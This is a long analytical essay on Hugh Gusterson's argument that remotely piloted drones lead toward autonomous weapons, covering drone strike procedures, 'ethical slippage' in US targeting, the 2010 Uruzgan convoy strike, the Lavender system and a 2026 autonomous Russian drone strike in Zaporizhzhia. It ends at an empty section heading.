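# Hugh Gusterson on how remotely piloted drones could lead to autonomous weapons

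## Who is Hugh Gusterson, and what has he said about autonomous weapons?

Hugh Gusterson is an English anthropologist who studies nuclear weapons scientists and military culture, and he has written about armed drones since at least 2013. In a few passages, he argues that the drones the United States flew over Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen will lead to machines that choose and kill people on their own, unless someone restrains their development. A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft flown from a distance by people who also decide when it fires. An autonomous weapon, which critics call a killer robot, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

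### From the weapons laboratory to the drone

Gusterson studied nuclear weapons before he studied drones. In *The best books on Drone Warfare*, a 2016 interview with Alec Ash, he said that he began fieldwork on nuclear weapons in the 1980s and was the first of the small group of anthropologists who now work on nuclear culture. His first fieldwork was at a nuclear weapons laboratory, where he tried to understand the designers on their own terms, but one of them stopped speaking to him after he likened nuclear tests to rituals.

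Gusterson earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1991 and taught at several American universities, including MIT and George Washington University. Since 2020 he has held a joint post in anthropology and in public policy and global affairs at the University of British Columbia, according to his staff page there, *Hugh Gusterson*. Besides academic books, he wrote more than 60 columns for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to *Hugh Gusterson*, his faculty page at George Mason University's Carter School. Veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project founded the magazine to warn about nuclear weapons, and Gusterson tried out early versions of some of his arguments about drones in his column there.

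Gusterson's book *Drone* (2016) came about more or less by accident. MIT Press had asked his wife, Allison Macfarlane, for a short book on nuclear reactors, but she was too busy and told the editor that her husband kept reading articles about drones. Gusterson writes that he aims to "reframe the debate in ways that might freshen up the discussion" (p. 7) rather than argue for or against drones. He told Drew Zackary, in an interview for the American Ethnological Society, that others already wrote better polemics than he could, and that a polemic pleases the people who agree with it and loses everyone else. He wanted readers who had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan to keep reading, and two or three drone operators later came up to him with what seemed a positive reaction.

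Although the book is mostly even-handed, its chapter on law concludes that American drone strikes outside official war zones are illegal. Gusterson told Zackary that he deliberately placed this chapter late, when he hoped he had earned the reader's trust. His 2013 column on drones shows none of this restraint, so the even-handedness is how he chose to write this one book and doesn't mean he has no view.

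### How a Predator or Reaper strike works

Much of the book's account of a strike comes from *Predator*, the memoir of the drone pilot Matt Martin. The Predator began as a reconnaissance aircraft in 1995, and the United States first used it to attack in October 2001. It was small and slow, usually flew at 10,000 to 15,000 feet, could stay up for about 24 hours and typically carried two Hellfire missiles. The Reaper, which followed in 2007, can fly twice as fast and twice as high with eight times the weight of weapons. Although both aircraft are called "unmanned", it takes roughly 170 people in several places to operate one.

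About seventy of those people work at an airfield near the patrol area, where they maintain the aircraft and attach the missiles. They also handle take-off and landing, because commands from the United States take about two seconds to arrive, and that delay raises the risk of a crash near the ground. Once the drone is out of their line of sight, they hand it over to a crew of three in a trailer, often in Nevada: a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence analyst. The pilot's commands travel by fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the Atlantic to a facility in Europe, which passes them to the aircraft by satellite. Video and instrument readings come back the same way. If the link fails, the drone circles by itself until contact resumes, and in the worst case it is supposed to return to its launch base. A Predator could therefore do some of its flying with nobody at the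 controls, but it could not fire that way.

Before a drone crew fires, commanders, analysts in the United States and often officers near the target watch the same video as the crew and confer with it by radio and typed chat. Military lawyers join the discussion of likely civilian deaths. A program called Bugsplat sometimes estimates the damage from different missiles and angles of attack.

Who approves the attack depends on the target. Gusterson told Ash that for senior insurgents, the president weighs the evidence and decides whether to add a name to the kill list. Drones then search for that person. An attack on a named person is called a personality strike. A crew may also see an unidentified person who seems to be planting a bomb, and ask permission to kill them based on that behaviour alone. This is called a signature strike.

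Martin's first kill, which Gusterson retells on pages 38 to 40, shows how a strike unfolds. Martin had followed a man with a mortar through the traffic of Sadr City, in Iraq, until the man parked in the courtyard of a house. A soldier directing air attacks from the ground cleared Martin to fire. Martin kept the drone circling until fuel became a worry, hoping the man would drive back on to an open road. He then picked an approach that would let a brick wall absorb some of the blast, flew the drone about twelve kilometres out and turned it back. At ten kilometres he told the sensor operator to switch on the laser that guides the missile, and at 8.7 he fired. A missile takes fifteen to thirty seconds to arrive, and in the last few seconds an old man walked into view. The missile killed both men. After a strike, the drone keeps circling while the crew counts the dead.

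Sometimes the chain produces no decision in time. On another day Martin's crew tracked a boat to a weapons cache on the Tigris, but the army brigade in charge of the area wanted to see the video before approving a shot, and by then the men had gone.

In Sadr City, people chose the target, approved the attack, delayed it and then carried it out. With an autonomous weapon, software would choose the target and fire. The last human act would be to switch the weapon on, perhaps hours before the attack and with no particular victim in mind.

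### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a weapon system finds a target, decides and attacks. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each decision to kill, as with Predators and Reapers. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody supervises the individual attack.

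The middle position can easily slip into full autonomy. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, describes a US Air Force goal of having one controller and a fleet of drones attack thirty-two targets. The controller would issue a flight plan, and the aircraft would take off, fly to the target and avoid the enemy's defences unassisted. The essay describes this as a "disquieting" place for a pilot to be, a single step from out of the loop. One likely reason for concern is that someone responsible for thirty-two targets can hardly study any of them as closely as Martin studied one courtyard.

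Under the definition above, a weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous even when a human supervises it, because it will attack if the supervisor does nothing. Gusterson does not discuss this case. In 2013 he wrote about drones that kill "without any humans in the loop", and in 2016 he wrote about a treaty that would keep a human in the loop.

### Pure and mixed drone warfare

Gusterson distinguishes two kinds of drone warfare by where a state uses piloted drones and what else it sends with them. In *mixed drone warfare*, drones fly alongside troops and crewed aircraft in an internationally recognised war zone, as they did in Afghanistan and Iraq. In *pure drone warfare*, the United States uses piloted drones alone to kill people in countries where it is not publicly at war, such as Yemen, Somalia and the tribal areas of Pakistan. The CIA or the military's special operations command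 usually ran these campaigns. By the figures in Gusterson's first chapter, about 80 percent of drone strikes took place over Afghanistan and Iraq, although the media often treat pure drone warfare as typical.

Mixed and pure drone wars differ partly in who can get hurt. By April 2014 more than 6,800 American troops had died in Iraq and Afghanistan, and none had died by enemy action in Yemen or Pakistan. In a mixed war, drone crews also watch over their own soldiers, and failing to save them may be as traumatic as killing. In a pure war, the crews' attention is mainly on the people they may kill. Gusterson admires *A Theory of the Drone* by the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou but faults him for overlooking this distinction. Chamayou writes as if drones made Americans invulnerable everywhere, but they didn't in Iraq and Afghanistan.

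Gusterson also bases his moral and legal judgement on the distinction. He told Ash that "it is not the technology that is the issue" and that he has "no problem at all" with drones in legitimate war zones. He even prefers them there to other weapons because they have the potential to distinguish better between fighters and civilians. But he would treat a drone strike in Yemen like a car bomb that American agents had planted in the capital, which everyone would call terrorism.

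That last remark doesn't fit autonomous weapons well. A state could send an autonomous drone into either sort of war, and the treaty that Gusterson describes in the book would require a human in the loop in both. The objection there is to something about the machine, or at least to what people let it decide, and doesn't depend on where the killing happens.

### What he has written on autonomy

Gusterson has said little about autonomous weapons. The earliest text is his *Which drone future will Americans choose?* (2013), a *Bulletin* column that compares America's position on drones with its position on nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. *The US Now Faces the Same Dilemma Over Drones*, a post by Lasrick on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the passage in which Gusterson says political leaders can either place clear limits on drones or give free rein to the inventors, officials and entrepreneurs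 who want to press ahead. If development continues unchecked, he expects drones to become smarter and spread to other countries, terrorists to use them against Americans at home, and the police to use them for surveillance and perhaps worse.

Gusterson discusses autonomy under the second of these forecasts, in one paragraph of four sentences. He writes that "the jackpot" for an engineer would be a drone that identifies and destroys targets with no human in the loop, and that the US military was already sponsoring research on such technology. He grants that the machines would bring short-term military advantages, but asks whether the world will be better off once several countries have "unleashed autonomous flying robots with a license to kill". He clearly thinks it won't be. He gives no evidence in the paragraph on how close such a drone was.

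Near the end of the column, Gusterson turns to alternatives. He mentions a drone summit that the antiwar group Code Pink had organised, and in a single sentence he approvingly lists an international ban on autonomous weapons among its "interesting ideas". He credits the proposal to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars.

The book discusses autonomous weapons in its conclusion, on pages 151 to 160, though its index has no entry for autonomy. Gusterson imagines two futures. In the bad one, insect-sized assassination drones at first need human approval to kill and later do not. In the better one, which he considers less likely, a treaty requires a human in the loop for every decision to kill, and an endnote cites ICRAC's call for such a requirement. He offers less evidence for these scenarios than in his chapters on piloted drones, which draw on memoirs,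 journalism and the testimony of survivors.

He has said little on the subject since. He did not discuss weapons that choose their own targets with Ash or Zackary, though he told Zackary that the attempt to "automate counterinsurgency" was part of what interested him in drones. He later co-edited *Life by Algorithms* with the anthropologist Catherine Besteman. The book is about what they call roboprocesses, automated procedures that take over decisions from people, and is relevant to autonomous weapons by analogy.

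The University of British Columbia's list of Gusterson's publications from 2022 to 2026 includes one title that refers to AI targeting, "It's All Lavender in Gaza", a two-page article in *Anthropology Today* (2024), and none that refers to autonomous weapons. Lavender is a system the Israeli military used to generate targets in the Gaza war. Informed Comment (2024) quotes a person who worked with it, who would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and felt that a human added nothing. The military had checked several hundred of the system's targets by hand and reportedly put its accuracy at 90 percent; the system then informed some 37,000 targeting decisions. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above, since a person still approved the targets, however briefly. Given the lack of other recent titles on these subjects, the column and the book's conclusion remain the places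 where Gusterson makes his case about autonomous weapons.

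## How does he think a piloted drone becomes an autonomous one?

Gusterson expects officials to take the human out of the loop in small steps, each with a plausible excuse. He tells this as a story on pages 152 and 153 of *Drone*, part of the bad future he imagines in the conclusion.

### The insect-sized assassin

In the story, the United States develops "kamikaze assassination micro" drones, or KAM drones, which are easy to mistake for large insects. They use facial recognition software to find a particular person. Some explode in the victim's face, and others fly into the neck and cut an artery with blades. The earliest ones send a photograph to controllers in Northern Virginia, who confirm the match and approve the strike.

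After a few months, the CIA director persuades the president that the software very rarely mistakes a stranger for the target, a claim that a newspaper investigation casts doubt on several years later. Meanwhile, a man who bombed an American consulate gets away because a contractor in Virginia is playing an online video game and takes too long to approve the match. The government then makes the drones fully autonomous. The CIA also argues that killing a few foreign leaders is better than fighting wars in which many more people would die. Mexican drug cartels get their own versions much sooner than the agency expected.

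The director's claim could be true and still mislead the president. Suppose the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, and the drones scan 50,000 faces in a city to find one man. They will flag about five strangers as well. A controller who looks carefully at each photograph can save most of those five, so even a very accurate system may need the controller.

Gusterson's endnote for the passage cites three articles, two of which concern real projects. One is a 2010 *Wired* report on an Air Force micro-drone. Popular Science's *Air Force’s Flying Assassin Robot Enters Final Development Stage* (2010) describes such a project, called Anubis, a small drone meant to track down and kill individuals. AeroVironment had won a $1.18 million contract for it. The other is Peter Finn's *A future for drones*, a 2011 *Washington Post* article about a test at Fort Benning, Georgia. Two model-sized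 planes searched the base for a coloured tarpaulin with no human guidance. After twenty minutes one found it and signalled the other to join it, and then a driverless car took a closer look. Finn expected later versions to search for a person, match the face and fire a missile. The third article comes from Natural News, an alternative-health website and a weak source on weapons.

The researchers Finn wrote about disagreed on how soon this would happen. The roboticist Ronald Arkin called lethal autonomy "inevitable", while Johann Borenstein, who ran a robotics laboratory at the University of Michigan, thought robots would lack common sense for another fifty years.

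In his 2013 column, Gusterson put more of the blame on the people who build drones. If a drone that needs no human is the engineer's "jackpot", somebody will try to make one whether or not an army has asked for it. The passage Lasrick quotes includes the excuses leaders could give for not setting limits: that drones will make Americans safer, or that "you can’t stop technology". In the book's story, the engineers have already done their work, and the CIA director does the persuading. The two accounts fit together well enough, with engineers making the autonomous drone possible and officials finding reasons to use it.

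### Ethical slippage

Gusterson calls the process that makes officials give way *ethical slippage*, the gradual loosening of the rules on whom a drone may kill. He had sketched in the column how the United States condemned Israel for arming drones, then armed its own and used them sparingly, and then fired them in more and more countries. Chapter 4 of the book has the detailed evidence, mostly from Pakistan and Afghanistan.

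American officials spoke in public as if every strike were a personality strike. According to the journalist Jeremy Scahill, whom Gusterson cites, officials typically took just under sixty days to build a file and get approval, and the approval lapsed after another sixty. Scahill claims they were more tempted to relax their standards as the deadline approached.

In 2008 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, proposed signature strikes, which did not require the CIA to know the target's name. President George W. Bush approved them as more Taliban fighters were crossing from Pakistan into Afghanistan, and the number of strikes rose sharply. Reuters found in 2010 that, of about 500 people the CIA believed it had killed by drone over the previous two years, only 14 were top-tier militants and another 25 were mid- to high-level organisers. Some State Department officials complained that the CIA would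 take "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp. In a variant called the double-tap strike, a drone waited over the site of an attack and then fired at the people who came to help.

The list of named targets also grew. General Bantz John Craddock, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered strikes on Afghan drug dealers whether or not they had any connection to the Taliban, which added thousands of people to the lists. The CIA also agreed to kill some of Pakistan's enemies in return for the use of Pakistani airspace. One was the tribal leader Nek Mohammad, who died in the first American drone strike in Pakistan, in June 2004. This case doesn't fit the word "slippage" very well, since the CIA was already departing from its own list in that first strike.

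Gusterson gives two main reasons for the loosening. One is that the CIA's inspector general warned in 2004 that officers might face prosecution for torturing prisoners, which made killing suspects more attractive than capturing them. The other is that the strikes tended to strengthen the insurgency they were meant to destroy. An internal Pentagon study by Rex Rivolo examined 200 cases from 2007 in which American forces had eliminated a local insurgent commander. Over the next thirty days, attacks with homemade bombs within three kilometres of the commander's base rose by an average of 40 percent. The new commander was often a relative who wanted revenge. Officials who still believed in the strikes then asked for looser rules and longer lists, which produced more insurgents.

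John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, claimed in 2011 that the strikes had not killed a single civilian. Gusterson sets this against three independent counts for Pakistan:

| Who counted | People killed | Civilians among them | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 2,438–3,942 | 416–959 | 10–40% |
| New America Foundation | 2,227–3,612 | 258–307 | 7–14% |
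| *Long War Journal* | 2,903 | 156 | about 5% |

Even the *Long War Journal*, which has close ties to the American military, reports a figure that flatly contradicts Brennan's. But these figures are totals for the whole campaign. Gusterson says on page 93 that looser targeting rules substantially raised the rate of civilian casualties. To show that, he would need to compare the years before and after the rules changed. His evidence that the rules loosened is much stronger than his evidence on how many extra civilians died as a result.

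### The rules tightened again

Gusterson also reports that slippage in Pakistan reversed. Strikes peaked in 2010 and then fell sharply, and civilian deaths dropped after 2011. In 2011, a CIA officer shot two men dead in Lahore, a drone strike killed dozens of tribal elders at a meeting to settle a dispute, and American commandos killed Osama bin Laden without telling Pakistan. The American ambassador warned that relations were close to breaking, and the White House slowed the strikes. The CIA also began to use smaller weapons and to aim at cars more often than houses. In May 2013, the White House announced that it would allow strikes only with "near certainty" that no civilian would be hurt.

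On page 156, Gusterson accepts this as evidence that governments can tighten the rules on drones, but he still considers the regulated future "the less likely of the two". In the bad future, drones become smaller, deadlier and cheaper, they spread to other states and armed groups, and the rules loosen again. He doesn't explain why the reversal in Pakistan should count for less than the earlier loosening, and the chapter alone could support either forecast. He may be pessimistic partly because the reversal took a series of diplomatic disasters and a partner government that the United States needed to keep.

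He doesn't think the technology alone determines whether piloted drones become autonomous. He warns against "drone essentialism", the belief that a weapon's technical features determine what people will do with it. The same drone can kill many civilians or few, depending on its crew's orders and training. He returned to drone essentialism and ethical slippage in a 2019 article, according to the Elliott School of International Affairs' *Professor Hugh Gusterson Featured in Current Anthropology* (2019).

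### From looser rules to no human

Even if the rules slip again, a government won't necessarily hand the decision to a machine. It could have people approve every strike under very loose rules, or let software attack only a short list of confirmed enemies. All the slippage in chapter 4 happened with humans in the loop, who proposed signature strikes, approved them and fired the missiles. Gusterson says only that future slippage would be "analogous" to what happened in Pakistan, and he leaves the link between looser rules and autonomy mostly implicit.

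The KAM drones in the story hunt named individuals, so they automate the personality strike, which is more careful than the signature strike. The signature strike might have seemed the more obvious link between piloted and autonomous drones, because it defines a target by a pattern of behaviour, and software can search for patterns.

The way the United States identified those named individuals is a better link. A drone's camera could not match a face on the ground to a photograph, so analysts relied on mobile phones. *Der Spiegel* found that if a suspect gave his name once on a monitored call, the voice match counted as positive identification for the next 24 hours and was enough to justify an airstrike. A former drone operator said that "we’re targeting a cell phone" in the hope that the right person was holding it. The military used this method to kill Zabet Amanullah, an Afghan politician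 in the middle of an election campaign, after someone logged his SIM card as a Taliban commander's. Once an officer's approval depends on a match between a signal and a database, it is a fairly small step to let the software approve the strike, as KAM drones do by matching faces.

Human approval also takes time. Martin's crew lost the men at the weapons cache on the Tigris because of that delay, and Gusterson told Ash that this happens often. If the kill list keeps growing, the people who must approve each strike will face more pressure to hurry or give up that role.

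The claim about false positives has a close parallel in Gaza. According to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, the Israeli military approved Lavender two weeks into the war, knowing that about one target in ten was wrong. Officers who accept that many errors while a person still signs off may soon stop requiring human approval, although in this case they kept it.

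None of this makes the last step inevitable, as one of Gusterson's own examples shows. German intelligence analysts in Afghanistan refused to pass on a phone's location unless someone had confirmed, at that moment, who was holding it. There were far fewer targeted killings in the areas they were responsible for. They were dealing with the same phones in the same war as the Americans, but chose to keep a real human check and accepted that they would miss some targets.

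### Are piloted drones the precursors?

Many people share Gusterson's fear. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who once worked for the US Department of Defense, describes the concern that American drones are precursors of autonomous weapons. He is not convinced, and thinks it is a mistake to judge all military robots by drone strikes, because armies also use robots to find sea mines, drive supply trucks and patrol coasts.

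Horowitz points out that weapons that have little to do with the Predator already used autonomy. More than two dozen militaries had guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. An operator normally picks the targets, but can switch the gun to automatic when too many missiles arrive at once. Israel's Harpy, a missile that circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then dives on it, was arguably fully autonomous. No military appeared to be planning an autonomous version of the Reaper.

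This is good evidence against the idea that armies will simply take the pilot out of a Reaper. It is weaker evidence against Gusterson's story, because a KAM drone destroys itself on its target instead of firing missiles and flying home. That makes it more like the Harpy than the Reaper. Horowitz himself mentions future missiles that could loiter for days and look for particular individuals, and says they would raise harder questions than the munitions of 2016.

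The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes piloted from autonomous weapons more sharply. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he sets remotely piloted drones aside because "they are not autonomous". His distinction depends on who chooses the targets. A chess programmer writes the rules and presses start, but the program chooses the moves, and an autonomous weapon chooses its targets in the same sense. By that test, a drone with a pilot is not autonomous, however loose the pilot's orders are.

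Russell also warns against using experience with piloted drones to predict what autonomous weapons will do. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that better target recognition will spare civilians, but they assume that armies will use these weapons much as they use drones now. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, many more civilians could die even if each weapon is more accurate.

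Yet the weapon that worries Russell most is nearly the same as Gusterson's. It is a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. Russell helped to make a short film about such devices, *Slaughterbots*, in 2017. His account of how they could be developed doesn't involve the CIA. He says all the necessary parts existed by 2015: small aircraft, software that could track people on video, programs that could make tactical decisions, and explosives. When he asked his robotics colleagues how long it would take to build an autonomous weapon, they said "18 months, tops".

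Gusterson thinks that once the people running a government are used to killing individuals by remote control, they will find it easier to let a machine do it. Russell is right that a piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, and a ban on one need not affect the other. But neither his definition nor Horowitz's examples refute Gusterson's claim. They do show that a country could acquire autonomous weapons without ever having run a drone campaign like the one in Pakistan.

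### Jamming and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

The war in Ukraine has given armies a reason for autonomy that is missing from Gusterson's account. Most piloted drones depend on a radio link. An enemy can jam it by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and then the pilot can neither see nor steer. Both armies steer some drones through fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam, but the length of the cable limits the drone's range. A drone that recognises its target with an onboard computer can attack without either link. Horowitz noted in 2016 that autonomy might help a munition get past an enemy's countermeasures. In a 2026 opinion piece for Help Net Security, *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, the security specialist Matthew Rosenquist describes Ukraine as a proving ground for weapons that resist electronic countermeasures and pursue targets without human control.

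Gusterson had little cause to think about this. As he says in chapter 5, the United States flew its drones over places where no one could shoot down even a slow aircraft. The link to Nevada generally held, and when approval came late, the people at the other end had caused the delay. Finn's article came closer to what happened in Ukraine, since it predicted that a sophisticated enemy would leave humans less time to deliberate and increase the need for machines that work alone.

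On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *The New York Times* investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officials and experts told the newspaper about the wreckage of this and other Molniya drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that hit the petrol station flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

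Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but that buyers can get them on resale markets. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so the experts could read its contents. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

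From this the investigators concluded that an operator probably programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and that the software picks the exact target, such as a propane tank, when the drone gets near. In this case the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments across the area, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls the deaths in this attack the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

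The findings come from one side in the war, and the newspaper's photographs show the computers from two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. The missing antenna doesn't prove that the drone was autonomous, because a drone on a fibre-optic cable doesn't need one. The code is better evidence. If the investigators have read it correctly, the drone was an autonomous weapon, although a person had chosen the petrol station and the software chose only what to hit there. The software did not select the three victims in the way a KAM drone would have.

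The change in Ukraine has come in stages, as Gusterson expected. At first a pilot steered the drone all the way. Then both armies began to use software that locks on to a target after the operator has chosen it. According to Meduza, this is still the only kind of machine vision they use on a large scale. Now both are testing drones that make the final choice themselves. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing them in occupied Crimea.

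Jamming also makes these steps harder to undo than the ones in Pakistan. The White House could tighten its rules there and lose little more than some chances to fire. In Ukraine, an army that insists on human approval must keep the drone connected to a pilot, either by a radio signal that the enemy can jam or by a cable that limits how far it can fly.

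## Who answers for a killing when no person decides?

Gusterson finds that hardly anyone has to answer for a drone strike, even when people make every decision. The government hides the strikes, the officers who decide on them are scattered across the world, and the American public has little reason to ask questions. An autonomous weapon would add another problem, because nobody would have chosen the particular person it killed.

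### Secret strikes

American drones had been killing people for about a decade before John Brennan formally acknowledged it in a 2012 speech. Even after that, CIA censors stopped Leon Panetta, the agency's former director, from mentioning drone strikes in his memoir. Embassy staff called the drones "Voldemorts", after the Harry Potter villain whose name people avoid saying.

The courts did little to end this silence. Gusterson describes the case of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who recruited for al-Qaeda in Yemen. His father asked a court to make the government justify putting his son on a death list, but the court refused. A drone killed al-Awlaki in 2011, and the government took three years to admit it had ordered his death. Harold Koh, who had helped build the legal case for such killings, complained after leaving office about the administration's "persistent and counterproductive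 lack of transparency".

According to *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (Elliott, 2011), the military apparently had a report on each airstrike but generally classified it, and kept no overall count of the civilians its drones killed. The secrecy continued after Obama left office. The New York Times later reported that a 2019 bombing in Syria had killed dozens of civilians and that the military had hidden it from the public. A top-secret unit called Talon Anvil had ordered the attack.

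### Who gave the order?

The confusion over who is in charge goes back to the first American drone strike, on October 7, 2001. A Predator was tracking the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Afghanistan. General Chuck Wald, who was in Saudi Arabia, believed he was running the operation, and he had two jets waiting to bomb the building where Omar was thought to be. Then he heard an unknown voice on the radio say "You are cleared to fire". The drone hit a vehicle outside and Omar escaped. Wald and his deputy turned to each other and asked who had done it.

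Gusterson draws on the defence analyst Peter Singer to explain why this happens. Armies used to be hierarchies in which generals set the strategy and junior officers ran the fight. Once everybody can watch the same video, generals start choosing the bombs, and officers in different places compete for control of the same drone. It is not always clear whose orders count, and each officer can assume that somebody else has checked the target.

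### A public that bears no cost

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. The term comes from insurance, where an insured driver may drive more recklessly than an uninsured one. Gusterson applies the idea to drones on pages 140 to 142, drawing on the political scientist Sarah Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag.

In his essay on perpetual peace, from the end of the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant thought that a monarch could declare war easily because he would not have to give up even "the pleasures of his table". Citizens would be more careful if their consent were necessary, because they would have to fight the war and pay for it. Kaag and Kreps argue that drones remove this restraint, because a president who can attack without sending troops no longer needs the public's permission and may not even have to explain what he is doing. Chamayou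 calls the result "democratic militarism".

Gusterson warns against taking Kant too literally. Voters in a democracy sometimes want a war, as the British did in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falklands, and a government that refuses them may fall. But he thinks elected leaders have good reason to fear a war that goes badly and kills many of their own people, as Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon learned from the Vietnam War.

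Gusterson's best evidence comes from Libya in 2011. The Obama administration said it didn't need approval from Congress under the War Powers Act, partly because no American ground troops were in the fighting. The absence of risk to Americans became a reason to avoid a vote. Libya is an imperfect example, since crewed aircraft also took part. Gusterson also cites polls in which more than 60 percent of Americans supported drone killings abroad. These polls are evidence that the public tolerated the strikes, but not that this led presidents to order more of them.

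A piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of physical danger, so replacing the pilot with software would save few American lives. But the work can still harm drone crews psychologically. A 2011 Pentagon study of 840 drone operators found that nearly half had high levels of stress and 4 percent had full post-traumatic stress disorder. One former operator, Brandon Bryant, watched on an infrared screen as a man bled to death after a missile strike, and later described it in an interview. After an autonomous strike there might be no such witness. Gusterson doesn't say so, but it follows from his argument that autonomous weapons would remove the last Americans who are harmed by the strikes and might speak about them.

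### Inventing stories about people on a screen

Drone crews watch people for hours without hearing what they say. Gusterson told Ash that this is almost like watching a silent movie, and that operators are tempted to fill in the dialogue. They decide who the people are and whether they are good or bad, a habit Gusterson calls *remote narrativization*.

Matt Martin's memoir has some harmless examples of the sort of guesswork that can get people killed. Martin once watched an Iraqi man mend a road with a broken shovel, and decided the man was tidying up in the hope that people would use the nearby mosque again. When an American convoy drove past and ruined the repairs, Martin thought the man looked defeated. Gusterson points out that he might have been furious. Another time Martin guessed that a building was a law office, although he couldn't make out the sign and didn't read Arabic.

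### The convoy in Uruzgan

Gusterson's main example is an attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on February 21, 2010. His account comes from the journalist David Cloud, who used interviews and the drone crew's recorded conversations. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) presents the official transcript, which the *Los Angeles Times* obtained through a freedom of information request.

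Before dawn, three vehicles were carrying shopkeepers, students, medical patients and families along a mountain road. Most of them were Hazaras, a people the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety, the geographer Derek Gregory writes in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay on the attack published on Geographical Imaginations. An American special forces team was searching a village several miles away, and intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack the team. A Predator crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for about four hours while analysts in Florida watched the same video.

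The crew soon decided these were insurgents and interpreted everything else accordingly. When the passengers stopped to pray, a crew member said, "This is definitely it, this is their force." When one driver flashed his headlights at another, the pilot of a second aircraft said they were signalling. The camera operator first thought a shape on the infrared image might be a warm spot where a man had been sitting, but fifteen minutes later he thought it was a rifle.

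The analysts in Florida had more doubts. Gregory follows their messages in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations. They reported a child near one of the vehicles, and then two. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to see children than rifles, and told the special forces team there were two "possible" children. Later the crew decided the children were in their early teens, and the air controller with the team replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. After two jets flew overhead, the vehicles turned away from the village. The analysts wrote that the vehicles were leaving and were too far away to be circling round for an attack, but the crew never passed this on.

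Others who might have stepped in did not. At the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, a captain three weeks into the job watched the video while his senior officers slept. No military lawyer looked at the case until about eight in the morning. The ground commander had requested air cover as a precaution, but by the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become an emergency call from troops under attack.

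Gusterson doesn't say who fired, but it was an army helicopter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Its crew stopped shooting when they saw brightly coloured clothes, a sign that women and children were present. Afghan villagers said 23 civilians had died, including children aged three and four. Gusterson says the United States admitted to 15 or 16 deaths, but U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

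He doesn't mention the punishments either. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American forces, reprimanded four officers, including brigade and battalion commanders, and admonished two junior officers, a milder punishment. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times. The army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, found the Predator crew's reports "inaccurate and unprofessional". But the crew belonged to the Air Force, so the army could not discipline them, and McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate.

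The crew's commanding officer protested that the air controller on the ground had been the first to lean towards a strike. Gregory sees merit in both views. He thinks critics who rely on the crew's transcript put too much of the blame on the crew, which is also a fair criticism of Gusterson's version.

### What does a human in the loop protect?

This case is awkward for anyone who wants to keep humans in the loop, because dozens of people were involved and together they mistook a group of families for a Taliban attack. Gusterson wants a treaty that requires human decisions, but he doesn't explain why humans should keep making these decisions when they can fail like this.

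His evidence suggests an answer, which is that people in the loop can disagree with one another. The analysts kept reporting children, the ground commander waited for hours before he approved the attack, and the helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw the clothes. None of this saved the people who died, but any of it might have. An autonomous weapon with the same blurred pictures could make the same mistake with nobody to object. If its designers had counted teenage boys as fighters, it would treat them as fighters every time.

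When a person makes the decision, investigators also have someone to question afterwards. One of McHale's investigators took the crew's commander through the transcript and pointed out 19 passages in which the crew seemed determined to confirm the target. The transcript showed where the crew's judgement had gone wrong.

For any of this to work, the people in the loop must be free to say no. Roboprocesses, the automated procedures that Gusterson and Besteman examine in *Life by Algorithms* (2019), can leave people in their jobs but take away their discretion, so that an official still signs the form but the procedure determines the answer. McGovern, a historian of science who interviewed the two editors, mentions farming, finance, schools and prisons among the book's subjects, but not weapons. The idea still fits the person who spent twenty seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

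### The archive and the court

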